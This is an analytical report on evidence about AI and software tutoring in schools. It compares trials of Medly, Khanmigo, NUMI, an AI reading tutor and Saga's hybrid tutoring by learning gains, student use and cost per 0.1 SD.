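Most schools aren't choosing between an AI tutor and a private one. In a 2025 paper, Greg Kestin and colleagues reported that Harvard undergraduates learned more physics with a purpose-built AI tutor than in an active-learning class. An instructor's time in class is already spread over many students, so a cost ratio based on a private tutor's hourly rate does not apply to this comparison.

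*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) describes trials that compared revising alone with using Medly, an AI tutor for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. The researchers randomly assigned pupils in biology, chemistry and physics to either a 30-minute Medly activity each week for four weeks or 30 minutes a week of revision with any other materials they liked. Medly pupils scored 2.56 marks higher on a 35-mark test, a gain of 0.33 SD (95% interval 0.18 to 0.48).

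Medly commissioned and paid for the evaluation, and the schools were already using its platform. Attrition is a larger concern, though it casts more doubt on the size of the gain than on its existence. Only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test took the second, with losses of 33.2% in the control group and 27.7% in the Medly group. If the missing pupils gained nothing from Medly, the average gain falls to about 1.85 marks, or 0.24 SD. The gain would disappear only if the missing Medly pupils would have scored nearly 7 marks below the missing control pupils, which is implausible.

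The test is a separate problem because it covered only the topics pupils had been revising, and their own teachers approved marks that an AI had proposed. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary. They give no price for Medly, so its cost per 0.1 SD cannot be calculated.

### From one session to a school year

A year of 36 weekly one-hour sessions would cost $2,700 with a $75 tutor and $2.40 in computing with Gemma. Adding the $115 for software and devices and the $90 for a lab supervisor from the hypothetical school in the previous section brings the AI version to about $207, roughly a thirteenth of the private tutor's cost. It is also about a sixth to a tenth of the $1,200 to $2,000 a year that the Chicago researchers estimated for high-dosage tutoring in American schools, which is still a large saving if students learn as much with the AI.

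StudentBench cannot settle whether it would, as the results for its human tutors show. Their 7-point gain is worth about 0.35 SD, which at $75 comes to a little over $20 per 0.1 SD. The Chicago estimate for tutoring in real schools was $2,500 per 0.1 SD. Schools are not overpaying a hundredfold. StudentBench tested students minutes after a lesson on the same topics, which picks up gains that may be narrow and may fade, and Northcutt and colleagues did not test anyone again later.

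Eedi's second trial, run with Google DeepMind, provides the best evidence so far on results over a longer period. It followed 1,179 students in ten British schools, who used the platform for 30 to 35 minutes a week for ten weeks. The 74 reports that students with a tutor, whether AI or human, got 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions right, against 43% for those with the platform's standard help. On a broad standardised maths test, neither kind of tutoring beat the standard help. This is not evidence that the AI taught worse, since the human tutors did no better. The students also had only about five and a half hours in total, far less than the 34 hours or more in the Saga trials. But if the gain on the broad test is zero, tutoring is not good value by that measure at any price per session.

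Other evidence favours human tutors. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that teaching maths with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that one tool had difficulty giving students good feedback.

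Every study here also scheduled students' time or paid for it. Students use these programs very little on their own. According to the National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring*, students who used one AI tutoring program averaged two to five minutes a week, which adds up to one to three StudentBench sessions over a 36-week school year.

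## Khanmigo in Tennessee middle schools

Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo has had the longest trial of any AI tutor in public schools. To address low use, the researchers put it into lessons that students already had to attend. Students then practised for about half an hour a week and their maths scores rose slightly, but they seldom talked to the tutor.

### The promise and the price

OpenAI gave Khan Academy early access to GPT-4, and Khan Academy built Khanmigo on it. In a 2023 TED Talk, Sal Khan promised every student on the planet an "artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor", according to the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. Khanmigo responds to requests for help with hints and questions rather than the solution.

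School districts at first paid $60 per student a year for Khanmigo. Kelly reports in *Khan Academy Cuts District Price of Khanmigo AI Teaching Assistant* that Khan Academy cut the price to $35 in November 2023 and said its engineers had reduced the computing cost. By the 2024–2026 Tennessee trial, a licence cost about $15, a quarter of the original price and less than 0.1% of what American public schools spend on each pupil.

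Cheaper licences did not get students to use Khanmigo. In April 2026 Khan said that for many students the chatbot had been "a non-event". Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher at an Indiana high school that adopted Khanmigo early, no longer uses it in class. She told the same reporter that her students found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer.

### A trial inside remedial lessons

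*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a trial in Hamilton County, the Tennessee district that includes Chattanooga. The district gives middle-school students MAP, a standardised test, three times a year and puts those with low maths scores into an extra maths session. The sessions last 25 to 40 minutes a day, with four to eight students and a specialist or classroom teacher.

In each school the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades carried on as before. The final sample had 18 schools and 53 grade-level groups, 28 with the program and 25 without. Two more schools had been due to take part, but staff at one moved students between grades and the other was too short of staff to run the sessions.

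Khan Academy used each student's MAP scores to set exercises at the right level, and Khanmigo was available in a chat window beside the exercises. In their control sessions, four schools used only software, ten mixed software with teaching, and four used no software. The most common program was Waggle, adaptive software from the district's curriculum supplier. The trial therefore tests whether Khan Academy with Khanmigo works better than the remedial teaching a district already provides, with the same staff and time.

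The trial cannot isolate the effect of the AI, because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. In the trial's registration, *AI-Powered Tutoring* (2024), Oreopoulos planned to give Khanmigo to every assigned student to have the best chance of detecting an effect of the whole package.

Students leave the remedial sessions once they catch up. If the program works, its most successful students leave first, so an analysis of only those who remain would compare its slowest learners with a broader mix of control students. Oreopoulos and Low therefore included everyone who had ever attended. By spring 2026, 40% of the students in the analysis were no longer in the sessions, which pulls the measured effect towards zero.

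### Small gains, mostly in the second year

Assignment to the program raised maths scores by 0.062 SD per school year, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to between the 52nd and 53rd. The 95% interval for the two years together runs from just below zero to about 0.13 SD, so the overall gain could be chance. The gain was 0.020 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.084 SD in the second, but the difference between the years could also be chance (p = 0.61).

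Oreopoulos and Low also estimate the effect of a full year in the sessions. In the second year the assigned students spent 61% of their terms in remedial maths, and dividing the effect of assignment by roughly that share gives 0.14 SD. The calculation assumes that students stop benefiting once they leave. If they keep some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high.

The trial was small for measuring an effect of this size. Oreopoulos and Low (2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education*) calculated in their May 2026 analysis plan that they could reliably detect a gain of at least 3.8 national percentile points per term (0.16 SD), but they found a gain of 1.3 points. The finished trial was more precise than the plan assumed, but the result is still borderline, with a p-value of 0.039 by the main method and 0.051 by one better suited to a modest number of groups. Small trials that find a significant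 effect also tend to overestimate it.

Students may benefit less from a second year with the program than from the first. Among students observed in both years, those newly assigned in the second year gained 0.219 SD, while those in their second year of assignment gained 0.093 SD. The comparison covers only about 1,000 students who were still doing badly enough to need remedial maths, so it is only weak evidence that the benefit shrinks as students get used to the program.

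Khan Academy uses MAP scores to choose each student's exercises, so the practice may match MAP more closely than it matches other tests. Tennessee's annual maths exam has no such link, so its results would be a useful check. Oreopoulos and Low registered the exam as a second main outcome, but the August 2026 version of the paper doesn't include the results, which they say they will add when final.

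### How students used the tutor

Assigned students, including those who had left the sessions, averaged 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy. Students still attending in the second year averaged 45 minutes. The timetable allowed more than two hours a week, but absences, cancelled sessions, testing weeks and other uses of the time took up most of it.

The researchers had records of every message that 563 assigned students sent to Khanmigo in 2025–26, matched to the exercises they were working on. Of these, 96% messaged it at least once, and the median student did so on a third of the days they practised. During stretches of work that contained a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful, the median student sent a message 17% of the time.

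Most of the messages contained little maths:

| Type of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on a suggested prompt, such as one asking for help checking an answer | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a demand for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as requests for jokes | 9.3% |

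Across about 94,000 messages, that is about 24 questions or steps of reasoning per student over the whole school year. The bare answers are hard to interpret because Khanmigo teaches by asking questions. A student who replies "48" may be answering as intended or making as little effort as possible.

When students talked to Khanmigo after a mistake, their conversations were short, with a median of three messages. Khanmigo therefore had a limited effect on their practice mainly because they rarely started conversations.

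### Practice or conversation

Oreopoulos and Low credit most of the gain to practice at the right level, partly because an hour on the program produced about as much learning as an hour on Khan Academy did before Khanmigo existed. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames, Brunskill and colleagues, 2026) provides the earlier figure, from a study of more than 200,000 American students between 2021 and 2023. They used Khan Academy for an average of 6.6 hours a year and gained 0.031 SD, or 0.0047 SD per hour.

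That study was not a randomised trial, so it had to allow for keen students and good teachers using the software more. Yamkovenko explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that the researchers followed the same students and teachers over several years. They measured each student's exposure by the average time their classmates spent on Khan Academy, so that a student's own burst of motivation could not affect the measure. They also checked whether more time on Khan Academy in maths went with better reading scores, which would have suggested that the teaching was improving in general, and found that it did not.

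The two studies are not fully independent of each other or of Khan Academy. Oreopoulos worked on both, Yamkovenko is Khan Academy's head of efficacy research, and Emma Brunskill of Stanford sits on its research advisory board (Stanford, 2026).

The expected gain from Khan Academy without AI is the hours students practised in Tennessee multiplied by the earlier study's returns per hour. The last column uses 0.0086 SD per hour, the return in classrooms that most efficiently turned practice into mastered skills.

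| School year | Hours of practice | Measured gain | Expected at the average return | Expected at the efficient return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 5.7 | 0.020 SD | 0.027 SD | 0.049 SD |
| 2025–26 | 10.8 | 0.084 SD | 0.051 SD | 0.093 SD |
| Both years | 8.6 | 0.062 SD | 0.040 SD | 0.074 SD |

The measured gains for the second year and for both years together fall between the two predictions, so practice alone could explain them. But the return was 0.0072 SD per hour, above the earlier average, even though two things should have lowered it. Eames and colleagues found lower returns for weaker students, and all the Tennessee students were behind. They were also giving up other remedial maths to use Khan Academy. Oreopoulos and Low attribute the higher return to regular, supervised sessions. Khanmigo could have contributed too, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true return could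 be close to zero or twice as high.

Among the assigned students, those who mastered more skills each week made larger learning gains. Students who chatted more with Khanmigo also gained slightly more, but the difference vanished when the researchers compared students who had mastered the same number of skills. This is weaker evidence against a benefit from chatting than it seems, because if Khanmigo helps students master skills, holding mastery constant hides that help.

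Khanmigo is unlikely to have caused most of the improvement. The best evidence is that students ignored it after five out of six mistakes.

### What $24 buys

The extra cost over the control classes was the $15 licence, since the district already ran and staffed the sessions. At 0.062 SD per year,

*$15 × 0.1 ÷ 0.062 = $24 per 0.1 SD*

which is about a hundredth of the $2,500 that the Chicago researchers estimated for high-dosage human tutoring. Dividing $15 by the 0.14 SD for full participants would give about $11, but that leaves out the students who had licences and no longer attended.

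The $24 is sensitive to what the calculation includes and to how much students practise:

| What the calculation assumes | Cost per student | Gain | Cost per 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence at the trial's price | $15 | 0.062 SD | $24 |
| Licence at the original price | $60 | 0.062 SD | $97 |
| Licence plus an $80,000 project manager | $104 | 0.062 SD | $168 |
| Licence, with the use seen in ordinary schools | $15 | 0.031 SD | $48 |

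The table includes a project manager because the researchers planned to have one. Their registration also included mandatory teacher training before the school year and weekly meetings with coaches. The $15 covers none of this. The $80,000 salary is a made-up figure, which the table divides among the roughly 900 students assigned to the program at any time in the second year. A larger district could divide it among more students. Oreopoulos and Low warn that other schools may not be able to reproduce the support that came with the research.

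The last row uses the 0.031 SD effect that Eames and colleagues found at average use, to show how value for money could fall as the program spreads to schools that don't protect time for it. Even with that smaller effect and the cost of the manager included, the program looks far better value than human tutoring.

The $24 leaves out the cost of the adult supervising the session, however, while the human tutoring figure includes the tutor's time. If a teacher costs $100,000 and leads eight remedial sessions a day with six students in each, the cost is about $2,080 per student, close to the $2,000 that high-dosage tutoring costs. A district that already runs such sessions can ignore this cost when it chooses what to do in them. A district that doesn't would have to pay it to get the same half-hour of weekly practice.

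Hamilton County did not save money on the program. It employed the same adults for the same sessions and also bought licences, which added to its spending unless it cancelled another program to pay for them. Doubling the groups to 12 students in the example would save about $1,040 per student, roughly 70 times the cost of the licence. But the trial did not vary group size or supervision, so nobody knows how much of the 0.062 SD gain would remain if either changed. Oreopoulos and Low say their results are not an argument for replacing tutors or teachers, since human tutoring still produces more learning per student.

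### Khan's reply and the redesign

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan emphasises the 0.14 SD figure. He argues that the headline figures of 0.06 and 0.08 understate the result because they include the two in five students who had left the sessions. He adds that 14 of the 18 schools used other software in their control classes, and that more than a quarter of the students had a special-education designation. His point about the control classes is a good one, since it is harder to show a gain over another program than over no program.

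But he misdescribes the 0.14 when he says the researchers isolated the students who stayed all year. They deliberately avoided that comparison and instead scaled up the 0.084 effect on everyone assigned. The two numbers are therefore the same result, with the same doubt about whether it differs from zero.

Khan also says that Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the study. Oreopoulos and Low thank its staff for guidance on the platform and help setting up the partnership with the district, which is normal for a trial of a company's or charity's product. Khan contrasts the result with the 0.45 SD gain in a trial of Khan Academy in Uttar Pradesh, India, where schools had extra help to get students practising. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) describes that trial.

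Khan largely agrees with the researchers about the tutor itself. He told Chalkbeat that the study had highlighted "how much motivation matters". Around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, far below the 96% who tried it in Tennessee's compulsory sessions.

Khan Academy responded by redesigning Khanmigo to offer help while students work, rather than waiting for them to ask. The new version, which it planned to give all its partner districts in summer 2026, treats a first attempt differently from a mistake. It also prompts students to explain how they reached an answer, according to Khan in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, though students can still ignore it.

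The trial ended before the full redesign reached its schools, but it did cover a first step. From 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students sent messages, either overall or after mistakes. It is not yet known whether the full redesign will do better.

### Putting help after the mistake

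*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment in the same district with NUMI, a maths tutor the researchers built, which students could not avoid so easily. They tested it on more than 6,000 middle-school students in March 2026. Each student used it for one class period and took a four-question test about a week later.

The researchers randomly gave half the students an AI tutor called NUMI, while the rest saw a worked solution after each mistake. NUMI walked students through the solution step by step after their first mistake, then alternated between a walkthrough and the written solution after later ones. Regardless of which help they received, half the students had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. The researchers expected this mastery rule to give students a reason to use the help, since copying an answer would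 not get them past the next question.

The rule on its own made students practise more but did not help them remember more a week later. They answered 4.6 more questions in the first exercise, and the share who got three in a row right rose by 29 percentage points.

Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and recovered better from mistakes. Among those under the mastery rule, the AI raised the chance of getting the next question right after a mistake by 8.5 percentage points. It also cut the attempts needed to reach a correct answer by about one, but added nearly three minutes to the time taken. Some of these differences may arise because the AI also changed which students made mistakes.

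A week later, 40.2% of the students with AI under the mastery rule correctly answered the question on the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without AI (p = 0.065). The two groups did about equally well on the matching question from a topic they had not practised. The 3.2-point gain on the practised topic is roughly as large as the gain from the practice itself, but it could be due to chance, and it comes from one question after one lesson.

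Students used this tutor much more than Khanmigo. Under the mastery rule, the average student went through 2.3 walkthroughs after mistakes in one class period, and 42% of students typed at least one substantive message about the maths. A program can therefore get students to accept help by building it into the exercise. However, students with the AI got through fewer questions, so they would cover less material in the fixed half-hour of a remedial session.

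*AI Tutoring After Mistakes* (2026) describes a planned trial of NUMI in Hamilton County's remedial maths sessions to test whether the trade is worthwhile over a year. The trial is due to run from August 2027 to June 2028.

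## Paying adults to get the software used

Unlike the Khanmigo trial, two other experiments varied how much adult support students had. Every student had the software, but the researchers gave only some students a person whose job was to help them use it.

### The 5 percent problem

Many students who have learning software barely use it, and companies' published results can hide this. Laurence Holt named the pattern in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*. A Khan Academy study of 99 school districts had reported a gain of 0.26 SD among students who used the site for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7% of students did so. If the others gained nothing, the average gain was about 0.01 SD. Holt adds that such diligent students might have done just as well with pencil and paper.

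A study of 181,000 students on a maths platform had similar results, according to the National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*. Only 5% used the platform for at least 30 minutes a week, and 41% never logged on. Differences between teachers, schools and districts explained 57% of the variation in use.

Some programs get higher use. The typical student on i-Ready, a reading and maths program with 14 million American users, spent 22 hours on it in 2021–22, according to the Center for Education Efficacy, Excellence, and Equity's *i-Ready Fast Facts* (2024). The company behind i-Ready says that about 60% of students in the early grades and 40% in middle school practise maths for the recommended time. Education Next's *The Practice Problem* reports that the company tells schools to use the program in class, and that close to 40% of its staff work solely in schools.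 i-Ready's higher use may therefore also depend on adults, including some the company employs.

Low use matters because learning rises roughly in line with practice. Emma Brunskill helped to analyse Khan Academy data covering use of up to about 30 hours a year. She says in Stanford's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) that the data showed no minimum amount of practice students needed before they benefited, although she had expected one. Students therefore lose some learning with each hour they skip, and the hours they do use become more expensive.

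### An AI reading tutor in two American districts

Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tested whether a human helper could increase children's use of an AI reading tutor. The two to five minutes a week mentioned earlier comes from their two trials. In one district, 174 children in grades one to five had access to the tutor at five after-school sites. In the other, 181 children in grades one to three had access during the school day. Children in both trials were meant to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. The tutor's provider said that children typically start to benefit at about 30 minutes of use a week.

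The researchers randomly assigned some children to work alone and others to work in groups of two to five with a helper. The helpers were after-school staff in the first district and middle-school pupils with good English results in the second. They began each session with a ten-minute chat, encouraged the children and fixed technical problems during 15 minutes on the platform, and ended with a short reflection. They did not teach reading. Children with a helper had half as much time on the platform per session as children working alone.

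Among the children working alone, 61% in the after-school district and 53% in the school-day district ever used the tutor. Average use was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week, respectively. In the weeks when children logged on, they averaged 13 minutes after school and 26 minutes in class, but they logged on in only about four weeks of the trial. Higher-achieving children were more likely to use the tutor, and children in special education less likely.

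Helpers added 1.0 minute of use a week in the after-school district, which could be chance, and 4.4 minutes in the school-day district. They did not raise the share of children who ever logged on. Spring reading scores were no better with a helper, and the estimated effects were slightly negative in both districts. Over the whole trial, helpers added only about 22 minutes of use in the after-school district and 98 in the school-day district. At the 0.0047 SD per hour that Eames and colleagues found for Khan Academy, 98 minutes would raise scores by less than 0.01 SD, far too little for a trial of 181 children to detect.

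The trials provide little evidence of how well the AI teaches, because both groups had it. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*. An older trial of a similar program did reach a high dosage. Evidence for ESSA, a website that reviews education research, reports that 178 struggling readers spent 20 to 25 minutes a day for seven months either using an early version of the reading tutor Amira or reading silently. The Amira group finished 0.64 SD ahead.

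### What an hour of use costs

Schools usually pay for software per student, so the price of an hour depends on how much students use it:

*cost per hour used = price per student ÷ hours used per student*

Robinson and colleagues do not name their platform or its price, so the table uses, as an illustration, the price of Amira, a program that listens to children reading aloud and corrects them. In a presentation to the North Dakota legislature, Amira's vendor offered the state extra places at $20 per student (Amira, 2025). The table assumes 22 weeks of use, roughly the average length of the trials.

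| | Minutes a week | Hours in 22 weeks | Licence cost per hour used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended use | 30 | 11 | $1.80 |
| School-day district, with helper | 9.7 | 3.5 | $5.60 |
| School-day district, alone | 5.2 | 1.9 | $10.40 |
| After-school district, with helper | 3.2 | 1.2 | $17 |
| After-school district, alone | 2.2 | 0.8 | $25 |

The rows with a helper leave out the helper's time.

Iowa's actual spending was even less efficient. The state spent $3 million on Amira licences in 2024, which gave about 105,000 children access (Iowa Department of Education, 2025) through summer 2025 (Opsahl, 2024). The department reported almost 4 million minutes of reading, or about 38 minutes per child over the year, although it described typical use as 20 to 30 minutes a week. The licences therefore cost $45 per hour of reading, about what the average online tutor in Britain charges for an hour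 of teaching. Iowa has since committed another $2.9 million.

States can limit this waste through their contracts. Utah reassigns maths licences that schools have not used within the first 60 days of the year, according to the Utah STEM Action Center's *K-12 Math Personalized Learning Software*. The Hechinger Report says participating districts now open and use every licence, though a student can open one and still practise for much less than 30 minutes a week. Holt suggests schools could pay only for time used. Either rule would reduce spending on unused software, but students might still practise very little.

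### Lab supervisors in Uttar Pradesh

The trial that Sal Khan contrasted with Tennessee's took place in government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. In 2023–24, 105 of these schools had Khan Academy, which is free, along with teacher training, a helpline and awards for the schools that did best. Only 44% of the 27,309 registered students logged on at all that year. Internet and power supplies were unreliable, registering students was slow, and teachers put other programmes first.

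For the following school year, Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly chose 28 of 83 schools to receive a lab supervisor two to four days a week for 31 weeks. The supervisors scheduled two compulsory Khan Academy sessions a week for every class in grades six to eight. They also showed students how to use the tablets, stopped them playing games, reported power and internet faults, and chose the exercises. Students who practised every week could earn medals and earphones. The other 55 schools kept Khan Academy and received initial training and encouragement.

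Students in the supervised schools practised for 47.4 minutes a week, compared with 7.2 minutes in the other schools, and mastered about three skills an hour instead of two, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening Implementation of Computer-assisted Learning (CAL) to Improve Student Math Outcomes*. About 15 minutes of the extra weekly practice took place outside school hours. Maths scores rose by 0.44 SD in schools assigned a supervisor, and by 0.46 to 0.47 SD after adjusting for schools that dropped the programme.

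Those figures leave out most of the schools where the programme failed. Five of the 28 supervised schools dropped out because they lacked devices, internet access or support. The researchers excluded six schools from the main analysis for suspected cheating on the first test, and four of those six were among the five dropouts. With all 28 supervised schools included, the effect of assignment falls to 0.33 SD and average practice to 39.6 minutes a week. These lower figures are the better guide for a government thinking of expanding the programme, because the programme will fail in some of its schools too.

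Missing test scores are a bigger weakness. In the sample behind the 0.44 SD, 58% of the estimated enrolment lacked one or both scores. In the larger sample, 41.5% of students in supervised schools and 46.2% in the others missed the final test. In the worst case for the programme, the extra students who sat the test in supervised schools would all be top scorers who would otherwise have been absent. They would make up about 8% of test-takers there, and removing the top 8% of a normal distribution lowers its average by about 0.16 SD. About half of the 0.33 SD gain would remain.

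One of the three researchers, Deepak Agarwal, works for Khan Academy. An outside agency wrote the tests and outside proctors supervised them, which limits how much he could have influenced the scores.

The programme cost about $14 per student over the 31 weeks, or roughly $24 for a full year. Supervisors' pay and training took 61% of the money, programme management 22%, and monitoring and motivational campaigns 17%. Using the 0.33 SD effect,

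*$14 × 0.1 ÷ 0.33 = about $4 per 0.1 SD*

and each extra hour of practice cost about 83 cents. The $14 does not cover tablets or internet access. The researchers had excluded seven schools that reported too little equipment, so extending the programme to schools like those would cost more. The state also kept its teachers, so the programme added to spending.

### Why supervision worked in one place

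In Uttar Pradesh, the supervisor's job was to make sure each session took place. The timetable reserved time for the sessions, students had to attend, and someone was accountable if a class missed its turn. Teachers had previously received the same software, training and encouragement, but they put the sessions off. In schools using Mindspark, another Indian program, use fell by about half at first when there was less supervision.

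The American helpers had the narrower job of keeping children motivated once a session had begun. But most of the lost time came from weeks in which children did not log on at all. Robinson told Chalkbeat that nobody knows why. Teachers may have given the children other work, which may have been useful.

At one American school, children working alone used the software for an average of 18 minutes a week, compared with one to three minutes at the other six sites. Children with helpers at that school averaged 27 minutes. Only 25 children there were in the trial, so these averages are uncertain, but the school's routine seems to have mattered more than the helper.

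Supervisors in Uttar Pradesh added about 1,000 minutes of practice per student over the year, even counting the schools that dropped out, while American helpers added 22 to 98. Other differences between the students may also have contributed to this gap, since the Indian students were older and lived at school, where families and after-school activities competed less for their time. The Indian trial also tested the supervisors, the compulsory sessions and the prizes together, so it cannot show whether a cheaper part of the package, such as the timetable rule, would have been enough.

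### Supervision at American wages

Supervision is cheap in Uttar Pradesh partly because wages are low. The median American teaching assistant earned $36,780 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Teacher Assistants*. Benefits make up 38.8% of what state and local governments spend on their employees, according to the bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). At that rate, one assistant costs a school about $60,000 a year.

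If the assistant supervises six 25-student sessions a day and every student attends twice a week, the assistant would cover 375 students at about $160 each. If management and monitoring took the same share of the budget as in Uttar Pradesh, the total would be about $260 per student. That is 11 times the yearly cost in India and about 1.5% of what American schools spend on each pupil.

The gain would probably be smaller too. Students in Uttar Pradesh gained about 0.019 SD for each extra hour of practice, four times the average return in the American study of Khan Academy. Better use of the time, more room for improvement and the novelty of having a supervisor could all have contributed. Khan Academy uses the American study to link an extra 30 minutes of practice a week to a gain of 0.09 to 0.18 SD. If American supervisors could add that much practice, the cost would be roughly $145 to $290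 per 0.1 SD, around a tenth of the $2,500 that Bhatt reports for high-dosage human tutoring.

Most of that advantage depends on large groups. Groups of four were typical in the American reading trials. An assistant who ran the same six sessions a day with groups that size would cover only 60 students, at about $1,000 each. That is half the price of high-dosage tutoring, and in those trials it would have bought one to four extra minutes a week.

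## Replacing part of a human tutor's time with software

An assistant who supervises 25 students at screens costs far less per student than a tutor with a group of four, but the assistant doesn't teach. Several American programmes have tried a compromise in which a tutor teaches some of the group while the others practise on software, and then they swap. Each tutor reaches more students, so the programme employs fewer tutors. The best evidence on these hybrids comes from Saga Education, which provides daily maths tutoring for high-school students.

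### Saga's groups of four

In Saga's original programme, each tutor works with two students at a time. In the cheaper version, four students share a tutor for a 50-minute period every school day. Two work with the tutor while the other two practise on ALEKS, a commercial adaptive maths program, and the pairs swap the next day. A tutor who teaches six periods a day therefore has 24 students instead of 12. Students still attend their ordinary maths class, and the tutoring replaces an elective or a study period.

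*Can Technology Facilitate Scale?* (Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues, 2024) tested the cheaper version with ninth-graders (aged about 14) at three high schools in Chicago and four in New York. It randomly assigned 2,005 students in 2018–19 and another 1,841 in 2019–20 to the programme or to their school's usual timetable. It excluded students who had missed more than 60% of the previous school year or failed at least three-quarters of their courses, so it provides little evidence about the students who are hardest to reach. In the first year, 79% of the students offered a place attended at least once.

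Students offered a place scored 0.19 SD higher in maths at the end of that year, and those who attended gained 0.23 SD. The gain was similar for students with low, average and high starting scores. The pandemic cancelled the second year's exams, but by the middle of each school year the programme had raised participants' maths grades by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale.

Saga's original version produced a gain of 0.28 SD among participants in earlier Chicago trials, so the hybrid seems to keep about four-fifths of it. But the two figures come from different trials in different years. The researchers had hoped to test both versions side by side but could not arrange it. The 95% interval for the hybrid runs from about 0.15 to 0.31 SD, which is compatible with losing none of the gain or nearly half of it.

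### The arithmetic of the saving

Bhatt and colleagues estimate that the hybrid cost about $2,200 per student, against $3,500 for the original. That is 37% less, although they describe the saving as about 30% in their summary. An ALEKS licence cost about $45. If doubling each tutor's students halved the cost of tutors and left everything else unchanged, the two totals imply the following split:

| Cost per student | Two students per tutor | Four students per tutor, with software |
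|---|---|---|
| Tutors | $2,690 | $1,345 |
| Software | $0 | $45 |
| Supervision, training and everything else | $810 | $810 |
| Total | $3,500 | $2,200 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from employing half as many tutors. If the software were free, the saving would grow by only $45. Doubling the group again, to eight students, would save about $670 more, half as much as the first doubling. Each student would then get a quarter of the tutor time provided in the original programme.

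The 37% saving may be an overestimate. The first year cost $2.1 million, which is $2,050 for each of the 1,028 students offered a place, or $2,585 for each of the 815 who attended. If the $3,500 for the original programme is also a cost per student who attended, the saving is 26%.

By either way of counting, the hybrid costs about $1,100 per 0.1 SD, as long as the cost and the gain cover the same students. The original programme, at $3,500 for a gain of 0.28 SD, costs $1,250 per 0.1 SD. The hybrid's price is roughly 30% lower, but its cost per 0.1 SD is only about 12% lower, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either effect. The stronger argument for the hybrid is that it halves the number of tutors a provider has to recruit.

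For a school without tutors, the hybrid would add about 12% to what American public schools spend on each pupil. Saga has since cut the price to between $1,800 and $2,200, according to Bhatt and colleagues.

### How much the software contributed

No group in the trial had a tutor on alternate days without ALEKS on the days in between, so the trial can't separate the effect of ALEKS from the effect of the tutor. Participants spent an average of 29 hours on ALEKS over the year, about two-thirds of what Saga had planned. Bhatt and colleagues compared the sets of students whose ALEKS use the trial had raised most with those whose use it had raised least, and found that each extra hour was associated with a gain of 0.007 SD.

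That rate probably credits the software with some of the tutors' work, because ALEKS and tutoring took place in the same period on alternate days, and a school with good attendance would have delivered more of both. At that rate, 29 hours would produce 0.20 SD, almost the whole effect, and it is hard to believe that the tutors contributed next to nothing. At the average return that Eames and colleagues found for Khan Academy, 29 hours would be worth about 0.14 SD. The software probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

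Students with better grades, reading scores and attendance used ALEKS more, even though a tutor sat at the same table. Software that depends on students' own effort may therefore do least for the students tutoring programmes are meant to help.

### Eight school systems try it

The University of Chicago Education Lab and the research organisation MDRC tested the idea at larger scale through the Personalized Learning Initiative. In 2023–24 they randomly assigned 17,330 students in eight school systems, including Chicago, Miami-Dade and schools across New Mexico. The standard version had three or four students per tutor, as many as Saga's hybrid. Six systems also ran a cheaper version, usually with up to eight students per tutor and software replacing some of the tutor's time. The exceptions were Rocketship, a group of charter schools, which used groups of eight without software, and Greenville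 in South Carolina, which used software without tutors.

The results come from Bhatt and colleagues' interim report:

| | Standard tutoring | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per student (preliminary) | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| Share of assigned students who attended | 86% | 79% |
| Hours received by those who attended | 17 | 13 |
| Gain among all students assigned | 0.046 SD | 0.065 SD |
| Gain among those who attended | 0.055 SD | 0.085 SD |
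| Cost per 0.1 SD, for those who attended | $3,600 | $1,400 |

The cheaper version looks better on every measure except attendance and hours, but the two gains may be equal, given their uncertainty, and the two columns don't cover the same schools or always the same subject. Students assigned to the cheaper version also started about 0.11 SD ahead of their control group in maths. The analysis adjusts for earlier scores but can't adjust for unmeasured differences. The $800 price gap is provisional too, since Bhatt's later costing put high-dosage tutoring at $1,203 per student as designed.

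### Does a hybrid keep most of the benefit?

Results from individual districts are less favourable to the claim than the pooled figures. These are the gains among students who attended:

| District | Human tutoring | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.01 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Fulton County, Georgia | 0.01 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Winston-Salem/Forsyth, North Carolina | 0.03 SD | 0.04 SD |
| Greenville, South Carolina | 0.11 SD | 0.03 SD (software only) |

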